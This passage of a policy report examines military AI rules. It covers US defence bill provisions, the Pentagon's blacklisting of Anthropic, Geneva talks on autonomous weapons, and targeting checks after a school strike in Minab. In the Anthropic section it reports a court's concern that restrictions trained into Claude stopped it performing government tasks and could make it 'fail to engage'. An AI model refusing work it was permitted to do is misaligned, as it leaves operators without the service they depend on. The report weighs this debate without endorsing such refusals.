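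The Senate rules would help mainly by putting the directive's review process into law. The Pentagon could no longer drop the process by rewriting its own policy, and the board that waives non-statutory requirements could not set it aside. The rules also give an important role to the independent weapons-testing office, which has lost much of its staff.

Which systems these proposals cover would depend on their definitions. The Senate framework covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might reach Maven. Another bill before the U.S. Congress would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the directive's wording is "select and engage". This broader wording would include weapons that only identify targets, but the system would still have to be a weapon.

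The incident repository's rule could easily miss a case like Minab, because Maven carried forward a false record that people had put into it, which is neither a system failure nor unintended behaviour in the usual sense. Congress could close this gap by requiring the Pentagon to log every strike on a target that turned out to be civilian, whatever caused the mistake.

Checking each fixed target against recent information from outside its file would most likely have stopped the strike, but none of the provisions described here requires it. A short rule could bar commanders from approving a fixed target until an analyst had compared its record with an image of a stated maximum age and searched public sources for civilian use. Commanders would want an exception for emergencies, and Congress would have to decide who could grant one, because commanders reportedly set aside earlier alerts about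 old intelligence in Iran.

The clauses about the Minab report would take effect only after the harm, but they are still worth having because lawmakers cannot know which checks to require until they know which ones failed. The Senate proposal to withhold the defense secretary's travel money would have put more pressure on the Pentagon than the House clause, because the Pentagon could not have avoided the withholding by keeping the investigation open.

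### Where the bill stands in December

*House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes the House bill's mandate to update AI and autonomous-weapons policy as separate from the Senate provisions. Such a mandate protects civilians only as well as the updated policy does, and Trump had already ordered an update.

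The Senate version has moved more slowly. The committee approved it 18 to 9. Kelly voted against the bill as a whole because of its cost and the administration's conduct over Iran. On 14 July, a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed despite a 50 to 46 majority in favour, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Such votes normally need 60 in favour to pass.

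The House and Senate must agree on one text before it can become law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that they had not yet negotiated and passed one, and that the hardest dispute was over total spending. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the policy bill and the defence spending bill together. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that lawmakers were still arguing on 5 December over provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

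No final text had appeared by then, so none of the fiscal 2027 provisions was law, and negotiators could still drop or rewrite any of them. Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January. If negotiators do not finish before then, lawmakers would have to reintroduce the AI rules, but the rules might have a better chance of passing because most come from Democratic bills.

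### Anthropic's two exceptions

Suppliers can limit military AI by refusing work, writing conditions into contracts or training their models to decline certain tasks. Google refused work when it left Project Maven. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying Claude, but with two exceptions.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic would not agree to its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company called domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights and said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Of the two objections, only the one to autonomous weapons could lapse as the models improved.

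After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Each side has since won one ruling in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contract work. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review that decision.

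The appeals court relied partly on evidence that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". It rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

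The majority in this ruling asked only whether the Pentagon had adequate grounds to see Claude's restrictions as a security risk, so the ruling does not settle whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

Other suppliers now face the same terms. The Arms Control Association reports that Pentagon policy requires AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Trump's June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable AI the military depends on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as directed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company that accepts these terms can still advise the military against a use but can no longer forbid it.

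Anthropic's two exceptions would not have protected the school in Minab even if the Pentagon had accepted them. The strike was not domestic surveillance, and officers approved the target, so Claude was not running an autonomous weapon. Under those exceptions, the Pentagon could still have used Claude to summarise intelligence or rank targets in Iran.

### Who should set the limits?

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the September ruling by saying that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". A military with five suppliers could also end up with five different sets of limits, and commanders need to know before an operation what their software will do.

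The argument is strongest against limits trained into a model, because a refusal might come as a surprise in the middle of a battle. It is weaker against contract terms, which a government can read in advance and reject. The two were hard to separate in this dispute because the appeals court found that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract terms through training.

The argument from democracy also has a gap. "Any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and the main US limit on autonomous weapons is a directive that appointed officials can rewrite or waive. If Congress passed the Senate rules, elected lawmakers would have set the limit, and a company would have less reason to insist on its own.

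Suppliers have a case for setting limits on how their AI is used because they have tested their models more than any customer has. A developer may know that its model becomes unreliable with unfamiliar images or gives confident answers without evidence, while a general who has seen only a successful demonstration may not. Officials also have a reason to discount a developer's warnings when their superiors judge them by how fast they deploy AI.

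But suppliers often know little about how the military uses their products, as Anthropic's chief executive admitted about Iran. A company that cannot see the targets, the sensors or the database cannot calculate its product's error rate in actual use. A company's knowledge of its own model is a good reason to make it disclose what it has tested and where the model fails, but a weaker reason to let it decide which operations go ahead.

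In the Minab case, the useful disclosure would have come from Palantir, not Anthropic, because Palantir knew what Maven checked and some of Maven's users apparently did not. A contract could require a supplier to state on the screen what its software does not verify, and the Pentagon could test whether users understand this. With a warning beside the school's entry that nobody had confirmed the site's use since a given date, the commander would still have made the decision, but would at least have known that a recent check was missing.

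## What international rules on human control have been proposed or agreed?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or with AI in targeting. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Many proposals build on the idea that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

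### The parts of meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Governments and campaigners still disagree about exactly what it requires, but most versions have four parts. Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to find and attack army lorries along a road. The commander would have to understand how the drones choose targets and when they fail, for instance if they tend to mistake buses for troop carriers. The commander would also have to limit what the drones may attack, where and for how long. Someone would need enough time and information to judge whether the attack was lawful, and someone would have to be able to call the drones off.

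The limits reduce mistakes even without human supervision. If 60 civilian lorries an hour use the road and the software wrongly selects one in 100, a ten-minute search would produce an average of 0.1 wrong selections, and a six-hour search 3.6. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but with limits on their targets, area and time of operation.

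The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), covers all four parts. Later versions changed the wording.

| Part | December 2025 draft | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Test in realistic simulations and train the people in command | How reliable the weapon must be |
| Limits | Restrict target types, area, duration and number of engagements | Every figure |
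| Time to judge | A human assesses the legal obligations | How long this takes and what the person must know |
| Power to stop | People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can disable itself | Whether a timer can replace a person |

### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Critics say almost any procedure could satisfy the phrase, even a 20-second approval. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is more flexible but no more precise.

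Diplomats spent much of their September 2026 session on the wording about human control. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected that "human judgment and control" could imply that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. It preferred "control and human judgment", arguing that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it.

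Singapore objected to continuous control because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but not against limits that people set in advance. The Patriot system's overly broad settings in 2003 showed that such limits need testing.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered a more precise standard at the same session. It said that people must control a weapon's effects in each attack, by being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It called measures such as limits on area and duration a minimum baseline, and acknowledged that they set no specific thresholds. Canada, by contrast, did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations.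 Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional.

Investigators could check some parts of the standard much more easily than others. If a launch order states which targets a drone may attack, within which boundaries and for how many minutes, investigators can compare it with the flight record. It is harder to establish whether an officer understood the software, although a test like those pilots take would provide some evidence.

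### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The ICRC proposes banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately anticipate and limit, and weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) words the second ban to cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

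The organisation argues that such weapons would almost always risk breaking the law, because they might attack civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. Better recognition software could weaken the first argument but would probably strengthen the second by making the weapons more useful. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said that better technology cannot fix the ethical problem of algorithms making life-and-death decisions, which she called a "moral red line", according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

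Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This rule would exclude, in the ICRC's example, a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard but, unlike a tank, it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it.

This proposal is among the most useful in the talks because it restricts autonomous weapons to objects whose appearance is good evidence of what they are. It would work less well for buildings identified from a database. Lawyers usually count barracks and military headquarters as military by nature, so a school still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility could wrongly qualify as a target.

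### The text that governments adopted in September

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. On 5 September 2026, the group adopted a set of non-binding "elements" that could go into a future agreement.

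The text begins by describing the weapons it covers. In a session recorded by the United Nations, the group's chair explained that a weapon is covered if it can select and attack targets by itself, whatever its primary function or its designers' intentions. A drone with such a mode would therefore be covered even if its makers expected pilots to fly it. Like the Pentagon's directive, the text distinguishes between a particular formation that officers have selected and a whole class of targets.

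According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

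Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records complaints in January that the December draft lacked earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft included such requirements, which the ICRC called essential, but the September text removed them again. Commanders need predictability to anticipate a weapon's effects, and investigators need traceability to find out why it attacked.

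The remaining obligations may add little to existing law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, and that the text should not be a basis for a binding agreement.

### Where the main powers stand

The United States prefers non-binding guidance. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation argued that existing law does not require stricter standards and that they could restrict legitimate military capabilities. Good faith is a much easier standard to meet because it concerns whether officers were sincere, so officers who trusted the false record in Minab may well have met it.

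Russia's delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September meeting to prepare for the November conference. The delegate said human control is important but each state should decide what form it takes. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to prevent. They might do so in some uses, but Russia's own experimental drone in Zaporizhzhia weakens the case for letting each state decide.

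China supports developing rules within the convention by consensus, but it is less clear which weapons it would give up. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined partly as weapons that nobody can stop once launched. Under that definition, a weapon with an off switch could remain legal. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* says China's approach keeps a rhetorical commitment to human control and "leaves ample room for interpretation".

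India called the September elements a strong and balanced foundation. It wants enough time for further structured discussion, opposes stigmatising new technology and does not want a rival process outside the convention. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) describes how India chaired the expert group in 2017 and helped lead it towards 11 guiding principles.

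By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding agreement. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its parties but short of the consensus needed. Austria's delegate argued that another round of discussion would not settle the open questions. Switzerland also wants a binding agreement, but would accept one that combines binding rules with political commitments.

### The decision of 21 November

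Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations at the convention's review conference, which began on 16 November. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted the negotiators to finish within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

On the first day, Russia delayed the conference by objecting to its agenda. The United States then proposed a five-year period to discuss optional guidelines. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The compromise, reached on 21 November, was to "elaborate" an agreement by 2028.

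The expert group will draft it and can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Nakamitsu has a point, because the group previously had only to list elements of an agreement and must now write one. But any party can still block the draft or insist that it be voluntary. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, notes that the consensus rule tends to produce only the minimum that all parties will accept.

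Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to join. The United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out of both earlier treaties. A treaty without those four countries could still discourage others from buying such weapons, but it would not bind the forces most likely to use the weapons on a large scale.

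### Resolutions, declarations and summits

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a few states cannot block its resolutions, but the resolutions are not legally binding. Its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 (The Ploughshares Monitor, *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2023). A second, in December 2024, called for informal consultations in New York in 2025 (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, 2024). In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations on a legally binding agreement.

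Some non-binding agreements cover other military uses of AI as well as weapons. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. By late 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. It calls for legal reviews, rigorous testing, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It also calls for staff to understand a system's limits well enough to avoid automation bias.

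The declaration understands military AI broadly enough to include decision-support systems such as Maven. If inquiry officials are right about what some Central Command staff expected of Maven, the United States fell short of the declaration three years after writing it. No body had the power to check whether it was complying.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a general call to action that the United States and China supported. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed principles that included human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. China did not sign, and neither did the United States,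 whose forces struck the school in Minab about three weeks later.

### Why the Geneva rules would not cover Maven

The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Maven recommends targets to people, so it falls outside the adopted description, and so do Lavender and the Gospel as Israeli officers described them. Writers sometimes blur this distinction. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's article lists the Gospel among weapons that reportedly have some autonomous capabilities.

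The focus on autonomous weapons is understandable, although the best-documented cases of possible over-reliance, in Gaza and Minab, involve people approving targets. Diplomats have struggled for a decade to define an autonomous weapon, and decision support is an even broader category that could include a spreadsheet of fuel stocks. Many states also fear that weapons that need no human approval will spread to armed groups.

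Parts of the December draft could apply to decision-support software with little change, including those on realistic testing, understandable screens, training, measures against automation bias and investigation of possible violations. More specific proposals for such software appear in academic papers, draft laws and official inquiries. The table applies the main ones to a fixed site whose record, like the Minab school's, is about ten years out of date.

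| Proposal | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Only if reviewers used the time to look outside the target file |
| Dated sources on screen | It would have exposed the risk, but commanders could have ignored it |
| Independent verification | Very probably |
| Logs of data, warnings and approvals | No, but investigators could trace the error |
| Published error rates | No |

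A minimum review time would rule out 20-second approvals like those officers reported from Gaza, but reviewers could comply by opening a file and waiting, without checking anything. Long reviews can also miss errors, as when about three weeks of review failed to prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Showing the age of the intelligence would be easy, but the software would have to show the right date. A record can have separate dates for its latest edit, its newest photograph and the last time someone confirmed what the building was for. Moving an old entry into a new database could update the edit date without changing the other two. Even a recent photograph is not enough if nobody compared it with the label.

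CNN's sources said that commanders in the Iran war overrode alerts about old intelligence, so software should do more than show the intelligence's date. It could refuse to send a fixed site for approval unless someone had checked in, say, the past 90 days what the site was used for. Commanders would want a way round this in emergencies, but requiring a named senior officer to give a written reason for each exception would make it harder to override 200 warnings at once.

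Independent verification is the proposal most likely to have saved the school, if the analyst had a recent image and had not seen the target's label. If 200 of the 1,000 first-day targets had needed a 20-minute check like this, about eight analysts could have finished the checks in one working day.

Logs could prevent later mistaken strikes, though they would not have prevented this one. If investigators found that a record had passed through review with an outdated label, they could search for other targets with the same history. The US Senate's draft defence bill would require logs, which would be more useful if they also recorded which warnings each officer saw, and if someone outside the chain of command could read them.

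Published error rates would do little to protect against a false record, though they might help an armed force decide which software to buy. A tester who counted only how accurately Maven displayed its data would mark the Minab entry correct. Even an error rate based on what the targets really were could look reassuring, because a list of 1,000 targets with one school on it would be 99.9 per cent accurate if the rest were correct.

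Governments could include these checks in the Geneva agreement, a separate declaration or their own military rules. Requiring independent verification of targets regardless of the software used would avoid much of the dispute over definitions, and the rule would apply whether a site came from Maven, a language model or a paper file. Foreign governments could rarely verify compliance because target lists are secret, so enforcement would depend mostly on national inspectors, courts and legislatures with access to the logs.
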